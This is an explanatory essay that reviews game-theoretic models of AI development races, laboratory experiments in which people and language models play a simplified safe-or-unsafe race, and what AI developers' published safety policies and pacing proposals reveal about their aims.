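If neither lab does the project, each expects 50(1 − d). If both do it, each expects 45, which is better if d is above 10%. But a lab that does the project alone expects only 25, so it will act alone only if d is above 50%. If its rival does the project, a lab that skips it expects 70(1 − d), which is more than 45 if d is below about 36%. So if both labs see convincing evidence that d is 30%, neither does the project, although each would expect 45 instead of 35 if both did.

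A lab might publish an alarming result to persuade its rival to slow down. The rival may suspect exaggeration, because the lab would benefit if only the rival slowed down. The early-warning paper finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A test raises an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the lab promised in advance to publish the result of a single test, an alarm should raise the rival's estimate to 60%. If the rival knows that the lab ran five independent tests and published only an alarming one, its estimate should rise to 38%, because five tests would produce at least one false alarm 41% of the time if the danger weren't real.

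According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can come close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is probably easiest when the rival has a similar system to test. But similar systems also mean a close race, in which a lab that pauses for safety work is most likely to lose its lead.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. Tan considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that some people expect to lead to cooperation. A warning shot would make developers expect a greater loss from a full disaster, but in Tan's model that loss cancels out of the decision to deploy first, and expecting a greater loss gives developers that think they are safer than their rivals more reason to hurry. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it is severe enough to bring in liability rules or an agreement to share the prize.

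### When both developers stop

Unlike Tan's model, *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh lets a developer see its rival stop and then respond. Two developers start at the same level, and each advances one level a year until it stops for good. A developer's income rises with its own level, falls with its rival's, and continues after the developer stops.

While either developer is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both developers' incomes. The rate at which such a disaster occurs is called the hazard. It is as if the disaster lay at an unknown level ahead, which the developers will never reach if both stop advancing.

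Suppose a developer's yearly income is

(1 + own level) / (1 + rival's level)

and the hazard is 0.1 a year. Each developer earns 1 a year at the start, and still earns 1 a year if both advance in step.

When both are at level t, a developer that takes a small step alone raises its income by a proportion 1/(1 + t) per level. This applies to all its future income, and the hazard threatens all its future income too, so the developer can compare the two rates directly. At level 4, going further raises its income at a rate of 20% a year and puts it at risk at a rate of 10% a year. It therefore continues, whatever its rival does. The two rates are equal when

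1/(1 + t) = 0.1

which gives t = 9. From there on, the developers stop as long as each can see at once whether the other has stopped. The argument works backwards:

1. Suppose A has stopped at level 9. B would now gain at most 10% a year by continuing alone, and that gain would shrink as it advanced. The hazard would stay at 10%, so B stops.
2. Now suppose both are still active at level 9. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop immediately. A would then keep an income of 1 with no further danger.
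3. If A continues instead, the best it can hope for is that B stays at level 9. Even then, the extra income wouldn't be worth the risk. If B also advances, A does worse still. A therefore stops, and the same reasoning applies to B.

Neither developer goes past level 9. By then nine years have passed, and the chance that a disaster has occurred is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%. Running this risk gained neither of them anything, because they advanced in step and neither one's income ever rose above 1. If they discount future income at 5% a year, the race is worth about 10 to each of them, while stopping at the start would have been worth 20.

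Each developer acts as if its rival were about to stop, and because of that mistake the race continues to level 9. Fudenberg and Koh show that this reasoning gives the highest level a race can reach when developers observe each other perfectly. The lowest level at which it can end is the one where a developer would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. Both limits are 9 in this example, but in others they differ, and the developers may stop at different times somewhere between them.

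A greater hazard makes the developers stop earlier, but it may not make the race much safer. If the hazard in the example doubles to 0.2, they stop at level 4. The chance of a disaster by then is 55%, almost as high as before, because the greater hazard nearly cancels the benefit of stopping earlier.

### When news of a stop arrives late

The backward argument fails if B doesn't notice that A has stopped. A's income then falls as B moves ahead, while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem with a different income formula:

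e^(0.5 × own level − 0.25 × rival's level)

The hazard is 1 a year, so if neither developer stops, disaster strikes after one year on average. A developer's own progress raises its income at a rate of 0.5 a year, half the hazard. With instant news, both therefore stop at the start. Each then earns 1 a year forever, which is worth 10 at the developers' discount rate of 10% a year. If both race until disaster strikes, each can expect income worth 1.18. A developer that stops while its rival keeps racing can expect 0.74.

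If news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay that averages more than 15 years, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a developer that stopped alone would probably face disaster before its rival responded. Stopping together at the start is still an equilibrium too.

If news travels faster than that, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, but each developer would prefer its rival to stop first. With an average delay of one month, a developer that stops first expects 9.06, and one that keeps racing until it hears the news expects 9.60. Both may keep racing longer than they would with instant news. If news travels fast, they don't race on for long, because the gain from stopping second is small and every extra day puts both incomes at risk. The expected extra racing time shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

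A slow response isn't always so harmful. With the income formula in the earlier example, endless racing is never an equilibrium if the rival has any chance of noticing a stop. At high levels, one more step hardly changes the ratio between the developers' positions, so a developer loses little by stopping and waiting for the rival to notice.

### When a rival might never stop

So far, each developer has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping paid. Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops whatever happens. A rational developer doesn't know which kind it faces. It has four options:

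- Stop together, on a date when a rational rival will also stop.
- Wait for proof, racing on until it learns that its rival has stopped.
- Stop first, in the hope that a rational rival will follow once it notices.
- Race until disaster strikes.

Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%, and the other figures stay the same. The options are then worth:

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race |
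|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | **1.51** | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | **1.65** | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | **1.82** | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When news about a rival takes three years to arrive, a developer that expects a rational rival to stop does best to stop at the same time. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would mean racing in dangerous conditions for too long.

When news takes one year, waiting for proof becomes the better choice. But a rational rival would reason the same way, so each would wait for the other to stop. Neither would stop first, because that is worth less than racing. Faster news therefore makes the agreement fail, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

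When news takes three months, a developer does better by stopping first than by racing forever, because a rational rival will follow quickly, so endless racing is no longer certain. In this example, faster news starts to hurt once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years and starts to help below about seven months. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two rational developers could still race forever up to 56% of the time with a three-month delay, and up to 30% of the time with instant news.

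More trust changes the picture. If news takes two years on average, there are three zones:

- If each developer thinks the other is less than 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational developers may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above 17%, stopping first is better than racing forever. The chance that two rational developers never stop is limited and falls quickly as trust grows. At 50%, it is at most about 4%.

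These percentages are low because racing is so destructive in the example. Cooperation is worth 10 and racing only 1.18, so even a small chance of cooperation is valuable. If the hazard were 0.6 and the discount rate 30%, a developer would need to be about 27% sure that its rival was rational before it would stop first, even with instant news, compared with only 5% under the original figures.

Below that point, better monitoring doesn't help. Some policymakers speak as if they were below it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone who believes this wouldn't benefit from learning about a Chinese pause sooner, because they don't expect one. They would first need evidence that China would stop if the United States did.

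### Pausing and starting again

In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops can never restart, but a real developer could pause for a few months. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets developers change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of a developer's top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced system is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level there is a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

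The developers can race at top speed, or they can pace, which means advancing together exactly as fast as safety research does. Suppose safety research moves at half their top speed. A developer's own progress raises its income at a rate of 2 per level, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and the hazard is the same anywhere above the safe level. If both pace instead of racing, each gives up growth of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 a year. If the leader slows down alone, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 a year, because its rival doesn't slow down too. In either case, they avoid the hazard. This gives two boundaries:

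| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | pacing |

With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 300% a year, pacing is worth 0.40 to each developer and racing 0.34. The high discount rate keeps the value of the example's fast-growing incomes finite. But a developer can't get the higher value by slowing down alone if its rival will catch up and keep racing. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that tries this gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing immediately.

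Pacing is stable in the middle range because each developer can threaten to race. Both pace as long as neither has raced, and if one races, both race forever. Faster safety research, a greater hazard, or more patience makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain.

### Why the two models disagree

With perfect observation, developers in *Racing to Ruin* never race past the point where a lone developer would stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two developers may race forever even when each can see exactly what the other is doing and both would prefer to pace. They may also cooperate in situations where *Racing to Ruin* has them keep racing.

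Suppose safety research barely moves, so that pacing amounts to stopping, and the hazard is 1.5. The boundaries in the table become 1 and 2, so stopping together is an equilibrium. If nobody could restart, the same incomes and hazard would lead to endless racing, because a developer whose rival had stopped for good could raise its income at a rate of 2 a year, more than the hazard, without fearing a response. A rival that can restart can punish a developer that keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that threats to restart could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

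The models also differ in whether stopping ends the danger immediately. In *Racing to Ruin*, it does, as long as both developers stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, systems that are already too advanced remain dangerous until safety research catches up, so pausing is less attractive if the developers are far past the safe level. With a hazard of 0.9 in the example, two developers who are tied will pause only if safety research needs less than about six weeks to catch up. More patient developers would wait longer.

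If the danger never ended, a constant hazard couldn't stop a race, because a developer would face the same risk whether it continued or not. The race would stop only if going further raised the hazard fast enough. Developers that already faced a severe permanent risk would race for longer, because they would have less future income to protect.

### Hidden internal models

A developer that has agreed to pace could secretly break the agreement by training a more advanced model and keeping it internal. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a model only when the developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. By then the developer has a lead, and its rival can respond only by racing from behind.

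The paper's formulas give the longest delay at which pacing remains an equilibrium. With the same incomes as before, it is:

| Hazard | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 1 month |
| 0.9 | about 7 months |
| 1 or more | any delay |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a short head start makes cheating worthwhile. At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer would rather pace even if nobody could punish it for racing.

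Shorter delays never hurt in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whereas faster news can hurt in *Racing to Ruin*, but only when news is slow and there is doubt about whether the rival will ever stop. If a developer is certain that its rival is rational, faster news only helps in that model too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, nobody doubts the rival's rationality, and the developers are already pacing when the game begins, so neither has a reason to wait for proof that the other has slowed down.

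Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. This would shorten the delay without requiring them to release the system. In their model, though, an internal system produces neither income nor danger until the developer deploys it. A real one could speed up its developer's research before then, which would make a hidden lead more valuable. If it could also cause a disaster from inside the company, the danger could begin before deployment, and rivals would be at risk before they knew that anyone had cheated.

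### What a developer keeps after it stops

In all these models, agreements to stop depend on developers still earning income afterwards. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops still sells what it has already built, and a disaster would destroy that income. In a strict winner-take-all race, a developer that stops before the finish has nothing to sell.

Suppose two developers each reach a breakthrough worth 100 at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, and racing causes a disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. If both race, each wins a third of the time, and a disaster comes first in the remaining third. Ignoring discounting, each expects 33 if both race and nothing if both stop. They would race even if the disaster rate were 20 a year, because each would still expect about 1, which is better than nothing.

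If each developer also has an existing business worth B, which it loses only in a disaster, racing is worth 33 plus two-thirds of B and stopping together is worth B. Stopping is better if B is more than 100. The threshold is the same for a developer whose rival has already stopped, so above it the backward argument works and both stop. A personal loss of more than 100 in a disaster would have the same effect.

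Income can also become more winner-take-all by degrees. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, a developer's share of the market depends on its lead, and the hazard grows as the technology advances. With figures that Fudenberg and Koh use in their charts, the race can go this far:

| Market share with a one-level lead | Highest level the race can reach | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 22% |
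| 73% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 88% | 4.7 | 94% |

The more customers a small lead attracts, the greater the danger has to be before either developer is willing to stop.

A developer that slows down can still win, unlike one that stops. Suppose the two developers without existing businesses could work at half speed with no danger. Their rates would fall to 0.1 a year, but each would win half the time, instead of a third when both race. If one raced anyway, it would win only 40% of the time, because racing would bring back the hazard. Slowing down together is therefore an equilibrium even though the winner takes everything. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that slowed down while its rival raced would win only 20% of the time.

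A developer that cares only about its chance of winning would make the same choices here. It would never agree to stop for good, however valuable its existing business, because it would give up its one-third chance of winning. It would agree to pace if it trusted its rival to do the same, because a disaster before the finish would prevent it from winning.

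## How people and language models play the race

The models described so far calculate what a developer with a known aim should do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead paid people to play a simple AI race, and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026. Their two main preregistered predictions were that people would choose safe development more often when unsafe development was riskier, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

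### The rules

Participants played online in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round each chose Safe (one step forward) or Unsafe (one and a half). Each round also paid income in experimental units worth 2p each:

| Own choice | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe paid 1.4 more than Safe whatever the rival did. Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

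Only players who finished first, alone or tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The two players could see each other's choices and progress.

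### What the participants did

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups, the two that the researchers had planned to compare. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each participant beforehand to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict how often participants chose Unsafe.

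Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first participants did not behave as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two in a simple comparison, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics and for the influence of paired players on each other.

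The exploratory analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. For someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the estimated chance was about 70% after the rival chose Unsafe. The size of the effect depends on the statistical method. The researchers' preplanned regression, which allows some pairs to choose Unsafe more often than others overall, puts the chance at only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

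Participants who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Where other participants would have an even chance of choosing Unsafe, they would have an estimated 57% chance, or 55% once the regression includes recent moves and positions in the race.

The effect of being ahead or behind is less clear than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a one-step lead lowered a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result is barely significant, and not significant if the regression omits the participant's first move. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same estimates imply that a one-step lead raised a 50% chance to about 54%. Averaged over all these situations, a lead had no clear effect. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

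Where followers did choose Unsafe more often, they may have wanted the extra payoff rather than a chance to catch up. A player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback and earns an extra 1.4 a round by choosing Unsafe. The gambling followers described earlier had a reason to choose Unsafe only if they could still win.

### Four strategies

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an imitation model similar to the one by Han and colleagues. It keeps that model's three strategies: always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, and starting with Safe and then copying the rival's previous move. It adds a fourth, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

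The rules of the game give each strategy's expected payoff against a rival that never changes its choice:

| Strategy | Maximum risk | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe | 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| | 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| | 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe first, then copy | 10% | 109.0 | 61.2 |
| | 60% | 101.8 | 27.2 |
| | 90% | 97.4 | 6.8 |
| Safe first, then copy | any | 59 | 16.6 |
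| Always Safe | any | 59 | 5.4 |

A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival wins the prize of 100 and earns 2.4 in each of nine rounds on average, for a total of 121.6. A 60% risk of losing it all reduces the expected payoff to 48.6. A player who opens with Unsafe and then copies the Safe rival also wins, by half a step, but chooses Unsafe only once, so the risk of a setback is 12% in a five-round race and lower in a longer one.

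This is why a population that always chooses Safe is never stable in the model. A player can overtake the others by choosing Unsafe once, with very little risk. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the equilibrium strategies are to always choose Unsafe, or to open with Unsafe and then copy. Either way, everyone chooses Unsafe in every round. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to open with Safe and then copy, so nobody chooses Unsafe.

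If players nearly always copy the more successful strategy, the model predicts Unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups, far from what people did. In the version that best fits the experiment, imitation is almost random. A player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more adopts it 62% of the time, compared with 50% when the two earn the same. The fitted model comes close to the data largely because earnings have little influence on behaviour in it. The researchers also chose the model's strategies after seeing the results, so the fit isn't an independent test.

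### Playing for the money or to win

The payoffs in the table show the best strategy for each aim. For a participant who wants to maximise payoff, opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival is the best of the four strategies, or within half a unit of the best, in every case but one. The exception is when the rival always chooses Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90%. The participant should then fall behind on purpose by choosing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards. This loses the race by half a step but earns 16.6 with no risk, whereas a tie has an expected payoff of 6.8.

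No strategy gives a player a better chance of finishing first than choosing Unsafe every time. This always beats a Safe rival and ties with an Unsafe one.

A player should therefore usually make the same first move under either aim. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a payoff-maximiser should open with Unsafe if it thinks its rival will either always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, with at least a 20% chance of Safe. The aims differ more once a player is ahead. With a maximum risk of 60%, a payoff-maximiser that is half a step ahead of a Safe rival should switch to Safe, because continuing with Unsafe would cut its expected payoff by more than half. A win-maximiser has no reason to switch, since a longer lead protects it if the rival speeds up. But if it counted only wins without a setback, it would switch too, because its chance of such a win is 92% with one Unsafe move and 40% with constant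 Unsafe play.

Participants chose Safe about 42% of the time, so they can't all have been consistent win-maximisers. They also tended to follow a rival's Safe move with one of their own, which fits maximising payoff better than maximising wins. But people who dislike exploiting a cooperative partner would do the same, whatever they thought about the prize. In the 10% group, where neither aim gives much reason to choose Safe, participants still chose it 36% of the time. Some may have misjudged the odds or reacted to the word "unsafe".

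The lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% groups is also inconclusive. The evolutionary model predicts a very large change because it assumes the whole population moves to a new equilibrium. But a payoff-maximiser would change only one move per race against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, and none against a Safe rival.

The right choice also depends on what a participant expected the rival to do. The researchers asked about this after the race, but the public data leave out the written answers. A cleaner test would pair each participant with a computer that openly chooses Unsafe in every round, with a maximum risk of 90%. Someone playing for money would choose Safe once and accept defeat, while someone playing to win would keep choosing Unsafe to stay level with the computer.

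### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models in the two-player race, with each model playing against itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
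| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, humans appeared in all eleven groups. GPT-5-nano played 95% of its races in three mostly Safe groups, and Claude Opus 5 played all of its races in two. A simple classifier used to identify players from five rounds was right 97% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 33% of the time for humans, because different people resembled different models.

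The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's. Gemini 3 Flash responded mainly to the level of risk, and its Unsafe rate fell from 100% at the lowest level to 54% at the highest.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate was 33%, so it must have mostly chosen Safe at the middle level too. This pattern is the more profitable one for two players who always make the same choice. If both choose Unsafe, each expects 61.2 at a maximum risk of 10% but only 27.2 at 60%, while two Safe players each expect 59 at any level. But either copy could have expected about 102 at the middle level by making a single Unsafe move. So the pattern doesn't maximise wins, and it isn't the best response to a rival that always chooses Safe.

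This is weak evidence about a model's aims, because Pham and colleagues didn't establish that the seven models understood the game. They ran their main comprehension test on a different model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but chose it up to about a third of the time in other stories with identical rules.

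Changing the short description of a company's executive from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking had an even larger effect, raising the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Anyone who used language models to simulate rival AI companies could therefore get very different results by changing the descriptions. Among the human participants, measured attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices.

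### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano:

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The incentive to choose Unsafe grows with the number of companies. If five companies always choose Safe, each gets a fifth of the prize, while one that breaks the tie with a single Unsafe move gets the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. But neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of companies, because the income per round also changes. When everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 per round if there are two companies but loses 0.2 if there are five.

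With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when last. When the executive was described as strongly risk-seeking, the order reversed, to 63% for leaders and 50% for companies in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from selection, because a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be leading. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

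### Earlier patent-race experiments

Economists had already tested how people respond to being ahead or behind in races where they chose how much to invest. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's prediction that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Tied players did invest more near the end of the race. But leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and investment mostly didn't vary with the gap as predicted. The race also didn't come close to a monopoly as the gap widened, so followers didn't simply give up.

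Later experiments found more support for the theory. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. Most of the races tended towards a lasting leader, and players invested most when they were close together. Small changes in the rules affected people's behaviour much less than the theory predicted.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played ten races each. Players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 each round, and higher effort cost more. Effort averaged about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. In theory, anyone two or more steps behind should have stopped investing at once, but many followers kept investing, even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Followers in Zizzo's race kept up with the leaders' investment, possibly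 because progress there depended partly on luck, whereas the steps forward in Kassab and Xie's race were certain.

These findings don't contradict those of Fernández Domingos and Han, because speed lowers a loser's income in a patent race but raises it in the AI race. A player losing a patent race pays for its effort and gets nothing back, so falling behind is a reason to slow down. Whether a follower speeds up or gives up may therefore depend less on how it feels about losing than on whether it has to pay for speed.

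### The limits of laboratory races

The AI race leaves out the danger that most concerns theorists, a disaster that harms everyone. A setback harms only the winner, and a loser's Unsafe choices harm nobody. This can change a player's best choice. Suppose a player who faces a constantly Unsafe rival has decided to lose. Under the experiment's rules, the player earns 16.6 by choosing Unsafe in all but one round and 5.4 by always choosing Safe. If losers could also suffer setbacks, with a maximum risk of 90%, the mostly Unsafe plan would be worth about 3.3, and always choosing Safe would be better.

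The experiment also can't measure how much competition increases unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a rival. The three groups differed only in the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but to test that idea they would need to add a group that played alone, or one in which second place earned part of the prize.

The stakes were small. The prize was £2, and choosing Unsafe instead of Safe added less than 3p to a round's income, so the pleasure of winning or the wish to seem responsible could easily have outweighed the money. Participants also played only one race each, so they had no chance to learn from one race to the next. Kassab and Xie's players moved closer to the theoretical predictions in the second half of their sessions.

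A company might behave differently from both people and language models. It has time to calculate, and its managers, investors and safety staff may disagree about how much winning is worth. It also has choices that players in these experiments didn't have, such as stopping, keeping a finished system internal, or hiding its progress from a rival.

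## What developers' conduct shows about their aims

An AI company doesn't publish its payoffs, so outsiders have to infer its aim from its behaviour. They can learn about it only from choices that a win-maximiser and a payoff-maximiser would make differently. Most behaviour doesn't help, because both hire good researchers, buy computing power and fix faults that would drive customers away.

### Three tests

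One test of a developer's aims is whether it accepts a lower chance of winning to make a disaster less likely. Suppose it can start training its next system now, with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance that a win is safe. If it first spends six weeks on safeguards, these figures become 55% and 90%. A safe win is worth 100, second place behind a safe rival is worth 40, and a disaster is worth 0. The expected payoff is 64 if the developer starts now and 67.5 if it waits, so a developer that maximises its expected payoff would wait. One that maximises its chance of winning would start now.

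A delay is evidence that a developer cares about something besides winning only if it lowers the developer's chance of winning. Suppose a developer waits for safeguards that also protect the system's weights from theft. Without them, there is a 20% chance of theft, which would cut the developer's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. Starting now therefore gives a 54% chance overall, while waiting gives 55%, so a developer that cared only about winning would also wait.

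Another test is whether a developer gives up revenue for secrecy. In the earlier example of a developer that could sell its model or keep it for research, a win-maximiser kept it regardless of lost sales, while a payoff-maximiser kept it only if the prize was large enough. But a developer that withholds a model to prevent misuse also loses revenue. How the developer uses the model while withholding it reveals more about its aims, because a win-maximiser would immediately use it for research.

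The last test, whether restraint depends on rank, is weaker than it looks. A company that will pause only while it is ahead may not put winning first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, a leader that maximises its payoff chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader that put winning first, and cared about safety only when it didn't reduce its chance of winning, would choose the same level. Outsiders can learn more from restraint when the race is close and slowing down could lose the developer its place.

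### Policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it wouldn't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

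- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.
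- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment fits either aim, for the reason given above. The second is harder for a win-maximiser to accept. Its odds would stay the same if all developers slowed down equally, but it would have to delay alone if its own safeguards were the weakest. Anthropic's stated reason fits a third aim, reducing the risk from the whole industry. A developer that races only because it thinks it would be the safest winner has a similar aim.

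None of this has much effect until a model counts as highly capable. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles in a way that probably results from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up comes near the second condition, but it covers only well-defined tasks. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that nobody else was close.

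Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic argued against its old policy partly because a pause would hurt the company, which gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy creates a similar temptation, because if Anthropic wanted to avoid pausing, it could decide that its rivals were close behind. The appendix sets a minimum, since Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

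In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition applies regardless of who is ahead. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

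A payoff-maximiser might want such a clause because, as in Polborn's model, matching a rival's looser standards can improve its odds of winning without adding danger. A win-maximiser would like the permission to loosen its standards but not the conditions, which bar it from doing so first or going as far as its rival. Outsiders would learn more about OpenAI's aims from how it applied the conditions than from their wording.

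### Offers to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is evidence about its signers rather than their employers, although a company that fears losing them has a reason to respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two depend on other people.

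Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A payoff-maximiser would welcome that arrangement. A win-maximiser could also accept it if its odds of winning stayed the same, and a leader's odds might even improve. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost, when Amodei later called for legislation, the founder of an AI video company objected that rules for firms with large legal teams would let the incumbents shut out newcomers.

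Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators as well. A win-maximising company that was behind would refuse a slowdown that protected the leader, so his agreement is slight evidence against that aim, unless OpenAI didn't think it was behind. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. A win-maximiser would accept that kind of restraint most readily, because it costs revenue but lets every company keep using its best systems for research.

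A developer gives up little by making an offer that depends on others when the others are unlikely to agree. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, yet Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a developer maximising its payoff in a coordination game would also keep racing until it expected its rivals to stop.

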